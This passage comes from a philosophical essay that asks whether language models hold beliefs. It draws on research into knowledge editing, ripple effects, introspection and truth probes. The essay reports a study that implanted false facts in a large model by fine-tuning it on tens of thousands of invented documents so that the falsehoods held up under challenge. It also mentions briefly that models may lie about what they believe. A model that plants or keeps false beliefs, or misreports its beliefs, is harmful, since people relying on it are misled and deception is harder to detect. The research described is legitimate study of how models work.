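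Something similar may happen in language models. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, reasoned that if an edit replaces a stored fact, it should work best at the layers where tracing finds that fact. They tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. At the layer that ROME normally edits, the tracing result and the success of the edit had a slight negative correlation (−0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last, including layers where tracing found little sign of the fact.

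Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and using editing methods other than ROME, and tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. This is evidence against the idea that ROME is so powerful that it hides the connection. They suggest that because a transformer accumulates information from layer to layer, a strong enough change at one layer can override what several others contribute. They still think tracing is informative about where a model carries a fact while it processes a prompt, but that is a separate question from where best to intervene to change the answer.

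Budding responds to this result by saying that a common factor may be spread over several layers. That is possible, but it doesn't answer the worry about List. Her more modest claim, that language models *can* have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, seems safe, because an edited model does have a common factor for its new fact. To show that the model also had a common factor for the original fact, researchers would have to disable something already in the unedited model and find that it then got all the paraphrases wrong.

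*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) paired edits with test questions of the opposite meaning. A model that has learned that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin, for example, should not answer "Berlin" when asked for a city where the tower is *not*. The study concludes that most of the apparent success of current editing methods comes from shortcuts that bypass the meaning of the edited sentence.

### What else should change

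If you came to believe that the Eiffel Tower was in Berlin, you could combine that with what you already know to infer that it was in Germany and that its ticket sellers probably spoke German. Stich's test of integration requires this kind of combination. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested for it by changing a fact in a language model and asking the model about related facts.

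In one of their examples, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The table shows GPT-2's average accuracy after edits of this general kind. MEMIT is a later version of ROME that changes many facts at once, and MEND uses a separate network to compute the change in the weights.

| What the model should get right | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences (Nicholas has Prince as a sibling) | 26.5% | 29.0% | 39.1% |
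| Combinations with facts about the new sibling (the profession of Prince's sibling) | 37.9% | 35.3% | 17.0% |
| Combinations with facts that lead to Prince (the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records) | 37.7% | 39.1% | 13.6% |
| Facts that should stay the same (Prince's mother) | 37.6% | 39.1% | 34.4% |

Cohen and colleagues counted only cases where the edit to the fact itself had succeeded and the model had previously got right the facts that the question was built on. The failures are therefore hard to attribute to a missing premise. They look more like the case of Stich's speaker, who fails to conclude that Chomsky is seriously mistaken.

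The resemblance is imperfect, though, because a completely isolated edit would leave the model's other answers unchanged. In a sample of 200 failures after ROME edits to GPT-2, the model gave its old answer in only 27%. It avoided answering in 31% and produced a wrong answer or irrelevant text in 42%. The edits also damaged unrelated facts, as the last row of the table shows. Many of these states did affect other answers, but not in the ways their content implied.

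The models did better when Cohen and colleagues left the weights alone and began the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. Accuracy was 29 points higher than with ROME on the 7-billion-weight LLaMA and more than 10 points higher on GPT-NeoX. So an inability to reason about the new fact can't fully explain the failures with ROME. The models often failed to use the fact as ROME had stored it.

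Newer editing methods also struggle with the logical consequences of an edit. *ChainEdit* (2025) calls these the most challenging kind of ripple effect. In tests on 100 edits about well-known subjects, *SUIT* (2025) reports 21% accuracy on logical consequences for the AlphaEdit method and 26% for its own. Both methods correctly answered about half the questions that combined the edit with facts about the new object, but none of those that required reaching the edited subject through another fact.

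The order of a transformer's layers may explain that zero. To name the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, the model first has to work out that the founder is Prince. If it does this only after the layer that contains the edit, the edit comes too early to affect the answer. A fact can then be available for some questions but not others, depending on when the model needs it. This isolation is less clear-cut than the kind Stich described.

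*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) finds that the spread of an edit also varies with how the model stores neighbouring facts. Edits tended to reach related facts more often when the original training had tied the relevant weights together. Very similar keys could interfere when two neighbouring facts needed different new answers. These are only correlations, but they suggest that an edit's spread depends partly on where the model stores facts, whereas the consequences of a belief should depend on its content.

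### Facts learned from thousands of documents

These defects might come from editing rather than from how models ordinarily store facts. People don't usually acquire beliefs through surgery on one part of the brain, and we wouldn't expect a belief acquired that way to fit well with their other beliefs.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared AlphaEdit with two gentler ways of introducing 24 false facts into Llama 3.3 70B. One was a persuasive prompt, and the other was training on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One false fact was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model about it directly and also had the model write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens and estimate what a bakery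 spends on maintaining its equipment.

The prompt and the documents both led the model to use the false fact in these less direct tasks, while AlphaEdit mostly did not. This is better evidence of integration than any of the edits provided, because the tasks can be several steps removed from the fact, as a bakery's maintenance budget is from the temperature of a cake.

The model may have inferred less than it seems. The researchers generated the documents from a detailed description of a world in which the fact was true, and the description included some of the fact's implications. If a document mentioned that ovens wear out sooner at high temperatures, the model could have learned the consequence directly instead of inferring it. Leaving selected consequences out of the documents and then asking the model about them would help show whether it can infer them.

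Slocum and colleagues also tested whether the model would keep to the facts when challenged. They told the model that someone had trained it on a falsehood and asked it to reason from first principles, and they had another model argue against the fact over four turns. The model usually kept to a fact it had learned from the documents but often abandoned one it had been given in the prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to treat facts in the prompt more like facts learned from documents. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the models still abandoned the facts under sustained challenge.

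Slocum and colleagues count this robustness as a sign of deeper belief. By Stich's standards, it is ambiguous, because resistance to argument is also typical of subdoxastic states, such as the one that registers displaced dots. The trained models also defended the false facts by citing supporting details, which is stronger evidence of belief because supplying reasons in an argument is part of what Stich expected a belief to do.

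One of the 24 facts was a false rule, that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Under this law, doubling the distance between two bodies divides the force by eight instead of four. A model can't apply the law by storing one new answer, because each distance needs a different one. The trained model used the law to solve physics problems and took it into account when estimating the chance of finding exoplanets.

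But when the researchers showed the model a text that stated the inverse cube law and asked what was wrong, it could identify the law as false. The model seems to have kept the correct law as well, and used one or the other depending on the task. If a physicist behaved like this, we would hesitate to say either that she believed the inverse cube law or that she didn't. More generally, the edited facts that most plainly contradicted basic knowledge were the least robust, and the researchers could use internal measurements to distinguish them from what the model had learned normally.

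### Putting a learned function into words

The inverse cube law is weak evidence about access, because the training documents stated it. A fair test would require a rule that the model learned without ever reading a description of it.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) came close to this. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on examples of functions with meaningless names. Suppose one function multiplies a number by 3 and adds 2. The model would see in separate training examples that an input of 4 gives 14 and an input of 10 gives 32, but it would never see a definition. Afterwards, with no examples in the prompt and without writing out any reasoning, the models could often define the function correctly. They could also compute its inverse, for instance by finding that an output of 17 requires an input of 5.

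The model could not have learned these definitions from a textbook, because the names meant nothing before the training. The results also compare well with ROME's. Meng and colleagues found that their edits worked in only one direction, so the model would need one edit to learn what Seattle's iconic landmark is and another to learn where that landmark stands. Computing an inverse is a modest kind of integration, because the model applies what it has learned to a question that was not in its training.

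The ability was unreliable, especially in the smaller model and for more complicated structures. It is also uncertain how the models arrived at their definitions. A model might compute a few outputs and work out a formula that fits them, as a linguist would, instead of recognizing the rule "from the inside", as Nagel required. To tell which happened, researchers could disable the mechanism that computes the function and ask for the definition again. They would also need to trace how the information reached the answer, because a model that worked out the formula from its own outputs would lose the definition too.

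Grammar is a harder case, because a model that states a rule of English may be repeating a grammar book. Asking it to analyse sentences from an invented language would prevent this, but the model could do that the way a linguist analyses a foreign language, without access to the rules that govern its own use of verbs.

Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, avoided this problem by asking models about sentences instead of rules. They compared the probabilities each model gave to two sentences as text, to measure which it favoured, and also asked the model which sentence was grammatical. Both methods gave accurate results across 21 open models, so the answers and the probabilities often agreed. But this agreement doesn't show that a model's answers come from access to its own probabilities, since two people who know English will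 also usually agree about a sentence without access to each other's thoughts.

Song, Hu and Mahowald therefore checked whether a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of a very similar model. If the answers drew on the model's own linguistic processing, they should have reflected its quirks. The researchers found no evidence that they did. Very similar models differ little, so the test could have missed weak access. But on Stich's account, human speakers at least have access to the judgments their language system produces about particular sentences, and these models did not clearly have even that access.

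Other recent results are more favourable. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3 70B and Gemma-3 27B prompts such as "According to the BBC, the capital of France is New York", then asked about the capital. While a model wrote out its reasoning, they measured how often they could decode "Paris" and "New York" from its activations, across all layers and positions. Strengthening one of the two steered the final answer as intended in 67% to 85% of cases. After seeing examples of the measurements, the models could often predict the score of one of their own states well above chance.

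That is a kind of access to an internal state. But Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues call any concept that appears in the activations in response to a prompt a "belief", and someone who hears an absurd claim about New York will think of New York without believing the claim. Predicting a score from examples also isn't the same as saying what the state is about. And the states concern the answer to one question, so even perfect reports of them would not include the rule that a model follows across questions.

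### Four standards for belief

Because a model's reports are unreliable, some philosophers have tried to define belief in a way that doesn't depend on them. *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a post by Levinstein and Herrmann, points out that models may make up an answer or even lie when asked what they believe. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking inside the model for something that marks sentences as true or false, and they give four standards for it:

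- *Accuracy*: the marks are mostly right on subjects where the model should know the truth.
- *Coherence*: the marks are logically consistent, cover combinations of sentences, and don't change when a sentence is reworded.
- *Uniformity*: the model marks truth in the same way whether the sentence is about cities or numbers.
- *Use*: the marks help to determine what the model writes.

All four standards come in degrees. Herrmann and Levinstein ask for several because probes that met only one had performed poorly. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes to separate true statements from false ones with impressive accuracy, but their data contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences like "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve. This happened even when they trained the probes on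 other negated sentences.

A probe could fail like this if it responds to whether words belong together, as "Paris", "capital" and "France" do. It would correctly classify "Paris is the capital of France" as true, but it would also classify "Paris is not the capital of France" as true. Many other properties coincide with truth on the sentences available for training, such as being easy to confirm online. Burns and colleagues had trained probes to give consistent answers instead of correct ones, but Levinstein and Herrmann found that these were fragile too. Such a probe could instead track what most Westerners believe, or what would be true in some imaginary world, because these are also fairly consistent.

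The evidence on uniformity was mixed at the time. Marks and Tegmark had found that the direction for truth could differ even between closely related statements about cities, depending on whether they contained a negation. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, have since applied all four standards, using linear probes on whole layers and on single attention heads. They report that large models are strongly sensitive to truth and that changing activations along the probes' directions reliably changes what the models do, but they found only moderate coherence. Training probes on varied data produced directions for truth that held across subjects, which suggests that some of the earlier failures came from narrow training data.

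Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs according to some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, on which a state is a belief if it plays roughly the right role. Stich would probably want a fuller account of that role. None of the four standards requires access. A model could meet them all while misreporting all its beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein would count this as an advantage of the standards, because they hope to detect deception.

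The standards don't quite require integration either. A model's verdicts can be coherent without any of them helping to produce another. A model might mark "Paris is in France", "Proust was French" and the combination of the two as true because all three appeared in its training text. Uniformity comes closer to requiring integration. If a model marks every truth in the same way, a later mechanism could in principle draw on any two of them, without the mismatch of formats that might keep Stich's stored rule out of ordinary reasoning. But a shared format only makes it possible to combine two facts, and Cohen and colleagues' edited models often failed to combine facts that they had.

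### From facts to rules

Herrmann and Levinstein designed their standards for sentences that a model can mark as true or false. They say that coherence and uniformity have no general counterpart for linguistic properties such as grammatical number. One could test whether a model marks the sentence "English verbs agree with their subjects" as true, but a positive result would only show how the model treats that textbook statement. The mechanism that selects the model's verbs may contain nothing for the model to mark as true.

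The standards can be adapted to rules. A rule is accurate if it is true of English, and the model uses it if disabling the mechanism behind it changes the verbs the model produces. Uniformity might mean that the same mechanism works in different kinds of sentence, as the circuit in Pythia-1b largely did. Coherence might mean that no other mechanism follows a conflicting rule. The LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied would do poorly on coherence, because some of its units tracked the subject and others tracked the most recent noun.

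But these stretched standards are close to what Davies already required for tacit knowledge, and a mechanism that affects only verbs could meet them. The standards are more demanding for facts, because the network has to mark truth in the same way for sentences about cities, penguins and Proust. Meeting them for a fact therefore brings a state somewhat closer to the generality that Stich expected of a belief, which meeting them for a rule of grammar need not do.

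Treutlein and colleagues' method could provide a more demanding test for rules. Researchers might fine-tune a model on sentences from the imaginary dialect in which verbs agree with the nearest noun, instead of telling it about the dialect. They could then ask it for the rule, whether a speaker of the dialect would find "The keys to the cabinet is rusty" odd, or how an English teacher should explain the difference from standard English to a pupil who speaks the dialect. The model could not have learned the dialect's rule from a grammar book, and to answer the question about the teacher it would have to combine that rule with knowledge of something other than verbs.
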